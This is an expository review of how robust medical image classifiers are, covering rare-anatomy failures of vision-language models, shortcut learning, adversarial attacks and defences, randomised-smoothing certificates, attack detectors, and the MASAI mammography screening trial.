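Some subgroups are too small to change average accuracy much. About 1 person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined, so the condition would make a program that always counted two kidneys wrong for only 0.2% of people. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 matching images of ordinary anatomy. They showed the images to 25 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and asked simple ones, such as how many fingers a hand has.

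| | Ordinary anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5, the best on rare anatomy | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |

Many wrong answers matched textbook anatomy. When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models answered "two" 96% of the time. A program that ignored the image and always gave the textbook answer would score close to 100% on ordinary anatomy and zero on rare anatomy, or about 50% overall, which is also about what the average model scored.

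Larger models did not do better. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% with 2 billion weights and 25.9% with 235 billion. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of the eight models and lowered it by 6 points for the eighth. When the prompt wrongly suggested unusual anatomy, models failed on ordinary images, so the text evidently influenced their reports strongly.

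The newest models in the test were from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 generation of 2025, and later models may do much better. The questions also tested whether models could see an anatomical difference, not whether they could make a diagnosis. Nobody altered these images, so they are better understood as an extreme case of a hidden subgroup than as "natural adversarial" examples, as Mayer and colleagues call them.

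### What theory can promise about a new hospital

Mathematics can limit how much worse a classifier will do elsewhere. Let $e_A(h)$ and $e_B(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ at hospitals A and B. Among all classifiers of the same kind, let $h^*$ be the one with the lowest combined error, $\lambda=e_A(h^*)+e_B(h^*)$. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the hospitals in how often any two such classifiers disagree. Then

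$$e_B(h)\le e_B(h^*)+P_B(h\ne h^*)\le e_B(h^*)+P_A(h\ne h^*)+D\le e_A(h)+\lambda+D .$$

The first step holds because, whenever $h$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The second replaces the disagreement at B with the disagreement at A, which can be smaller by at most $D$. The third holds because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

This bound is almost useless for chest X-rays. In the tests by Zech and colleagues, a network that outputs "yes" for NIH X-rays would have disagreed with one that always outputs "no" on 99.95% of NIH images and at most 0.02% of Mount Sinai images, so $D$ is at least 99.9%. The bound then allows nearly any error rate at the new hospital, although the measured loss in AUC was modest. Developers can reduce $D$ by restricting the network to features that look the same at both sites. But if every positive X-ray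 comes from one source and every negative one from another, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, removing everything that distinguishes the sources also removes the signs of disease. Even with a small $D$, estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled images from the new hospital.

A second limit is that data from one hospital may not show why a feature predicts a disease. A faint texture that predicts pneumothorax could come from the collapsed lung or from the portable machine used for the sickest patients. If both explanations predict the same images and labels at one hospital, no number of X-rays from there can show which is correct. At a hospital that uses one machine for everyone, the texture would still predict pneumothorax only if the collapsed lung produced it.

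Data from several hospitals can therefore expose a cue that depends on local habits, but not one that accompanies the disease everywhere. Vallée looks for an internal representation $Z^*$ whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment $E$:

$$P(Y\mid Z^*,E)=P(Y\mid Z^*).$$

A chest drain could nearly meet this condition, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat pneumothoraces. A network that relied on drains might transfer well between hospitals and still miss untreated patients in every emergency department. Vallée also requires the representation to correspond to a physiological mechanism, which would exclude the drain, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. For pneumothorax, a more direct remedy is to test the network on X-rays taken before treatment.

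### Whether shortcuts and adversarial examples share a cause

Adversarial examples and shortcuts both arise partly because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found would also be shortcuts if they came from the scanner rather than the disease. Zech's results make such features plausible in X-rays, because a network could identify the hospital from most regions of an image, even without a visible marker.

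D'Amour and colleagues analysed two-layer networks with random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. Two such networks can have the same test error and still compute very different functions. Adding one small change, chosen to harm one of the networks, to every test input roughly tripled that network's error but hardly affected the other's. In this model, the training data leave some directions undetermined, which makes each network vulnerable to a particular distribution shift. A new scanner, however, changes images in ways that don't depend on any network's weights. The result therefore shows that vulnerability to attack and failure at a new hospital can have a common cause, but not that they usually do.

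Adversarial training has had mixed results. It helped with degraded images in most of the MedMNIST tasks, but in the study by Han, Nebelung and colleagues it slightly worsened some diagnoses at another institution.

Visible shortcuts are the clearest evidence against a single cause for the two problems. A chest drain or a metal marker is large and bright, so changing the image by a few grey levels cannot remove it. Ilyas and colleagues would call it a robust feature. Adversarial training could even increase a network's reliance on drains, because if an attack can erase a faint lung edge but not a drain, the drain becomes the safer cue. The two problems therefore probably overlap for faint traces of scanners and image processing, but not for objects anyone can see.

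Researchers could test this with Zech's design by covering the metal markers and other visible labels, then training networks with and without adversarial training on both the balanced set and the most unbalanced one. If the networks recognise hospitals by faint traces, adversarial training should shrink the gap between internal and external AUC for networks trained on the unbalanced set. With the markers uncovered, most of the gap should return. Detecting the difference would require an external hospital with far more pneumonia cases than Indiana's 39.

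## What robustness tests and guarantees can establish

To test whether a classifier ignores harmless changes to an X-ray, researchers must first decide which changes are harmless. Most studies do this by choosing a norm and a perturbation budget. For a medical image, the choice of norm can determine whether a network can score better on the test by missing disease.

### Which changes are harmless

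In a greyscale chest X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, noise that changes every pixel by 4/255 has an L2 norm of 224 × 4/255, or about 3.5. A small lesion that brightens a 5 × 5 pixel square by 0.2, or 51/255, has an L2 norm of 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. A radiologist would ignore the noise and report the lesion, yet the lesion is the smaller change in the L2 norm. An L2 budget that covers the noise therefore also covers the lesion, and a network robust within that budget would have to give the same answer with and without the lesion. A maximum-norm budget of 4/255 covers the noise but not the lesion.

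As with the faint lung edge, the image halfway between the two X-rays limits how robust any classifier can be. It is 0.5 from each in the L2 norm and can receive only one diagnosis, while the two X-rays have different correct diagnoses. If a classifier diagnoses both X-rays correctly, some L2 change of 0.5 must therefore alter its diagnosis of at least one of them. This limit holds even though the noise is seven times as long as that change.

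In this example, the conflict comes from the L2 norm, not from the image. A program could average the 25 pixels and report a lesion whenever the average is more than 0.1 above the background. An attacker who changes every pixel by 4/255 can shift that average by at most 0.016. With an L2 budget of 3.5, the attacker could change only those 25 pixels and shift their average by 0.7.

The maximum norm has the same problem with fainter signs. If the lesion were only six grey levels brighter than its surroundings, a change of three levels would reach the halfway image, and robustness at a budget of 4/255 would require the network to give the same label with or without the lesion. Filtering out noise can also remove signs of disease. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 7 × 7 square around it would suppress much of the noise but also halve the contrast of the 5 × 5 lesion. Dong and colleagues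 warn that cleaning an image before classification is riskier for medical images than for photographs, because the informative regions are so small.

Both norms also exclude changes that a radiologist would ignore. Gamma correction, a common contrast adjustment, replaces each pixel value $x$ with $x^\gamma$. With $\gamma=1.1$, a mid-grey pixel becomes about 8.5 grey levels darker, which exceeds a budget of 4/255. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) avoids this by setting the budget on $\gamma$ instead of the pixels. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* uses text prompts to describe larger changes, such as those in shape, size or style. For medical images, someone would have to check each description, because a change in heart size can be the diagnosis.

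A budget also relies on every image having one correct label. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave less than its top score to 69 of the cancers found at screening. For 21 of these, only one of the two radiologists had selected the mammogram for further discussion. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are even harder to label. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, studied the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two radiologists sorted the mammograms into true negatives, false negatives and cases with "minimal signs".

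If a tiny change flips a network's answer on a mammogram with minimal signs of disease, it is unclear whether either answer was an error. Test designers could report such images separately. They could also ask clinicians to judge the altered images, as Han, Hu and colleagues did with electrocardiograms.

### When an attack finds nothing

Even with an agreed budget, accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed attack may have been too weak. The exact value is seldom practical to calculate. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) note in *CalCErt* that the problem is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

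A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows how loose the bound can be. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and classifies them together, using the responses of several layers. An operation called CrossMax then rescales the layers' scores and, for each class, keeps the third-highest. Its designers, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, reported high robust accuracy without adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from the published code and attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255.

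| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD against a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the defence's random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The network had hardly been robust. Its random noise and CrossMax had made the loss so jagged that gradients rarely pointed towards an adversarial example, a problem known as gradient masking. An existing check would have shown that the original attack was weak. It retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then counts how often the attack finds one. The original attack found one for only 60% of images.

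The defence had also looked convincing because changing an image to raise its "cat" score added features that looked like a cat. Robust networks often have gradients that make sense to people, but this network had them despite having little robustness.

The evaluators also made a mistake, which Fort found. Their first attack ran in several stages and applied the limit to the change made in each stage, not to the total change from the original image, which could be ten times the limit. The corrected attack still broke the defence. The team now recommends saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. That check would be just as useful in a medical study, where an oversized change could also alter the correct diagnosis.

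### A guarantee from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters a given prediction. A method called randomised smoothing can provide one for networks of any size. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a stronger guarantee for it. The method builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing one, $f$. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with $f$, and returns the most common answer:

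$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If the most common answer has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the output of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share $p$ of a normal distribution below it. With two classes, the proof goes as follows.

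1. Adding a change $\delta$ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The answer stays the same if the original class still wins more than half of the copies.
2. Nothing is known about $f$ except that the class won a share $p$ before the move. Among all classifiers with that share, the one that loses most from the move has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.
3. For that worst classifier, the share after the move is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. This is above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

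Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about $f$.

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The noise of four grey levels per pixel had an L2 norm of 3.5, about 11 times as much. A change of 0.32 spread evenly over the X-ray is about a third of a grey level per pixel. But ordinary noise of four grey levels would probably have little effect on the classifier, because smoothing already adds noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels. The certificate cannot rule out that a specially chosen change with a norm between 0.32 and 3.5 could alter the classification.

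Increasing $\sigma$ does not solve the problem. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if the network classifies every copy the same way, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$. To cover the noise, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 0.92, or 235 grey levels, which is nearly the whole range from black to white.

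A small lesion would disappear long before that. Suppose the network is given the lesion's location and averages its 25 pixels. With $\sigma=0.25$, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.1 gives the right answer on 97.7% of the noisy copies. The radius is then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, equal to the limit set by the halfway image. Doubling $\sigma$ reduces $p$ to 84.1% and leaves the radius at 0.5. A real network also has to search the whole image, which contains 1,936 separate squares of 5 × 5 pixels. With $\sigma=0.25$ and the same cut-off, about 44 of them would look like lesions in each noisy copy of a healthy X-ray.

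A larger certified radius is not always better, because the certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same for every change within the radius, including changes that make the patient look ill. If an X-ray correctly classified as healthy had a certified radius of 1.1, the certificate would prove that the network misses any lesion whose addition changes the image by less than 1.1.

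On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test photographs with one classifier, and within a radius of 3.0 for 12% with another. Their clean accuracies were 67% and 44%, so here too the gain in robustness came with a loss of accuracy. The base network also has to train on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply if it has trained only on clean ones. Certification takes 110 seconds per photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. A hospital that wanted only the smoothed answer, without a certified radius, could get it from 100 noisy copies of the image in a fraction of a second.

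### Certificates on medical images

Retraining a large medical model on noisy images is often impractical, so *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only its text prompts. A medical vision-language model classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "an X-ray image of a pneumonia patient". *PromptSmooth* replaces most of the words with adjustable numbers and trains these on noisy versions of 16 labelled images per class. The table gives the share of 500 test images that the smoothed classifier got right with a certified radius of at least the stated value. The second column gives the score for always predicting the same class, assuming equally common classes.

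| Images | Same answer every time | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, nine classes | 11% | 78.2% | 67.6% | 52.2% | 35.6% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19, two classes | 50% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 47.6% | 42.8% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia, three classes | 33% | 34.4% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 23.6% |

The results for colon tissue are informative, though a radius of 0.5 on these colour images, spread evenly, changes each value by only about a third of a grey level. The X-ray results are much weaker. A program that gives every image the same label has an unlimited certified radius, so it would match or beat most of the X-ray figures.

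The team reported higher figures for a version that also adjusts the prompts to each test image. On colon tissue, it reached 73.2% at a radius of 0.75, compared with 35.6% for the version in the table. But Cohen's theorem applies only to a fixed classifier. If an attacker altered the image, the method would learn different prompts from it, which would change the classifier. The certificate for the original image does not cover this new classifier, so the lower figures are more reliable.

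Researchers have also extended certificates to other medical outputs. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies smoothing to networks that outline structures in an image. Fillioux and colleagues studied calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated network is 80% confident in each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 should be correct. An attack could make the confidence misleading without changing any diagnosis.

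Their method groups predictions by confidence and limits the mismatch in group $k$, for L2 changes up to $R$, to

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cal}}_k+\epsilon_{\text{stat}}+L_kR .$$

The first term is the mismatch on unaltered images, and the second accounts for the limited number of images. The third estimates how much an attack can change the confidence, where $L_k$ is the steepest gradient of the confidence at any image in the group.

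Two of these terms do not provide the guarantee the method needs. The gradient at an image can be small even if the confidence changes steeply a short distance away. The statistical term covers sampling error, but not the wrong answers an attack creates. With vision transformers and $R=0.1$, the limit held for 90% to 99% of groups on eight medical datasets. On three datasets whose test images differed from the training images, it held for as few as 23% of groups with a ResNet-18. Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory and acknowledge the gradient approximation. Their limit is a useful estimate, but not a certificate in the same sense as Cohen's.

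### How often ordinary changes cause errors

Hospitals that expect no attacker may care more about how often an ordinary change causes an error than about whether some harmful change exists. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure this as the probability that a random change leaves the classifier $f$ with the correct answer $y$:

$$R(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],\qquad \|\delta\|\le\gamma .$$

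The person running the test has to choose the distribution of $\delta$, for example blur of various strengths.

On PathMNIST, the collection of colon tissue images that Mouton and colleagues also used, a standard ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68%. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% for out-of-focus images and 40.20% for motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but hardly more robust to motion blur, at 40.74%. Both networks were more robust to changes in colour saturation, at about 77%.

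These figures depend on how strong the blur was and how many changes the team sampled for each image, and the study reports neither. They also apply only when blur is present. If one image in 50 were blurred like this and the rest were clean, ResNet-18's overall accuracy would fall only from 90.7% to 89.7%. But a laboratory with a faulty scanner could have blur in every image. To predict errors in practice, researchers would need to measure how often each kind of degradation occurs and how severe it is.

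*Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* acknowledges a related limitation, which is that it tested each perturbation at only one severity. An adversarially trained classifier did poorly on the common perturbations in that study, whereas in the tests by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training helped with most of the degraded images. Testing a classifier's robustness to attacks therefore cannot replace testing it with realistic blur and noise.

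If 1,000 random changes to an image cause no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate for such changes is below 0.3%. This helps estimate everyday performance but does not rule out an attack, because the changes an attacker needs can be far rarer than that.

### Claims of near-complete detection

Some researchers try to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. An early detector by Ma and colleagues had near-perfect results on medical images, but Levy and colleagues later bypassed such detectors with attacks designed to evade them. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) reports detecting up to 99.8% of attacks on radiological images.

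Their detector adds weak random noise to an image eight times and takes the median of the network's outputs. If the median differs from the output for the original image by more than a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The idea is that noise hardly affects the diagnosis of an ordinary image but disrupts a carefully built attack, so the output moves back towards the correct class. The researchers tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs.

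The 99.8% figure is the best of 36 combinations of network, dataset and attack. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.0% of unaltered images. These averages exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. When the researchers counted all 624 chest X-rays for one network, including failed attacks and images the network had already misread, detection fell to 86.1%. That figure somewhat understates the protection, since missing a failed attack does no harm.

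The false alarms matter more if attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital processes a million images and an attacker has altered 100 of them. At the average rates, the detector would catch about 95 and raise roughly 30,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 300 would be real. This might still be acceptable if an alarm just sent the image to a radiologist.

More seriously, the attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, so the altered images lay just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back. A determined attacker would push the images further past it. Han, Hu and colleagues had already made an altered heart tracing that still fooled the network in all 1,000 noisy versions they tried, although they smoothed the noise. An attacker who knows about the detector can also average the gradient over many noisy copies, a technique that helped to break Ensemble Everything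 Everywhere. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that a noise-resistant attack is hard to create, but they did not try to build one.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten earlier detectors and found that many failed even against attackers who did not know which detector was in use. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, later proved that a very good detector would imply a very good classifier. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly classifies every image altered by up to $\varepsilon$. The following procedure then correctly classifies every image altered by up to $\varepsilon/2$.

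1. If the detector accepts the altered image, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search within a distance of $\varepsilon/2$ for an image it accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within the search radius. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from the original, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance. The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

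The classifier implied by the October 2026 detector is less surprising. Three of the four attacks used to test the detector changed pixels by up to about 1% of their range, so complete protection against such changes would imply a classifier robust to changes of 0.5%, or 1.3 grey levels. Rodriguez and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-8 probably withstood larger changes on most chest X-rays, so the theorem does not refute the claim. But the study did not test an attack designed against the detector, so it shows only that the detector catches standard attacks that stop early.

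### What a clinical trial adds

None of these tests measures whether patients benefit. The best evidence on that comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*). The organisers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and marked suspicious areas for them.

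| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% (95% interval 76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |

Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the women explain the higher detection rate (p = 0.031). The trial also used the images, equipment and radiologists of a real screening programme, so it included ordinary variation that nobody had to specify in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

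The evidence on missed cancers is less decisive. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. They succeeded, but the upper end of their estimate was an 18% increase. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 would have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended, or never. Overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm, also raises the share detected. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

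An average over 53,000 women per group can also hide rare failures. If some unusual feature made the software fail for one woman in 10,000, the AI group would have included about five such women, and most would not have had cancer. Ten more interval cancers would have raised the group's rate from 1.55 to about 1.74 per 1,000, still slightly below the rate without AI.

The Norwegian study suggests what such failures might look like. Of 1,254 cancers, 26 received the lowest of ten risk scores, although 23 of these were interval cancers and may not have been visible on the mammogram. In MASAI, only one radiologist read examinations that scored below 10. Under that rule, the 21 Norwegian cancers that only one of two radiologists had selected could have been missed. If chance decided which radiologist read each examination, about half of the 21 would probably be missed. In MASAI, other cancers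 that the software helped to find evidently outweighed any such losses.

No one in the trial altered images on purpose, so its results don't rule out a robust accuracy of zero. At least one radiologist also read every mammogram and could overrule the software. This protection may be weaker than it sounds, because in smaller studies that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. Some systems make diagnoses without a specialist checking the images. In a 900-person trial that Sánchez cites, one such system detected 87.2% of diabetic retinopathy cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other participants.

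Trial results also apply to a particular version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that MASAI used version 1.7 of the mammography program Transpara, and compares that version with version 2.1 on the same cancers. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with the same average accuracy can fail on different images, so a hospital that installs an update would need to test it again on blurred images, unusual patients and images from its own scanners, even if it performs better on average.
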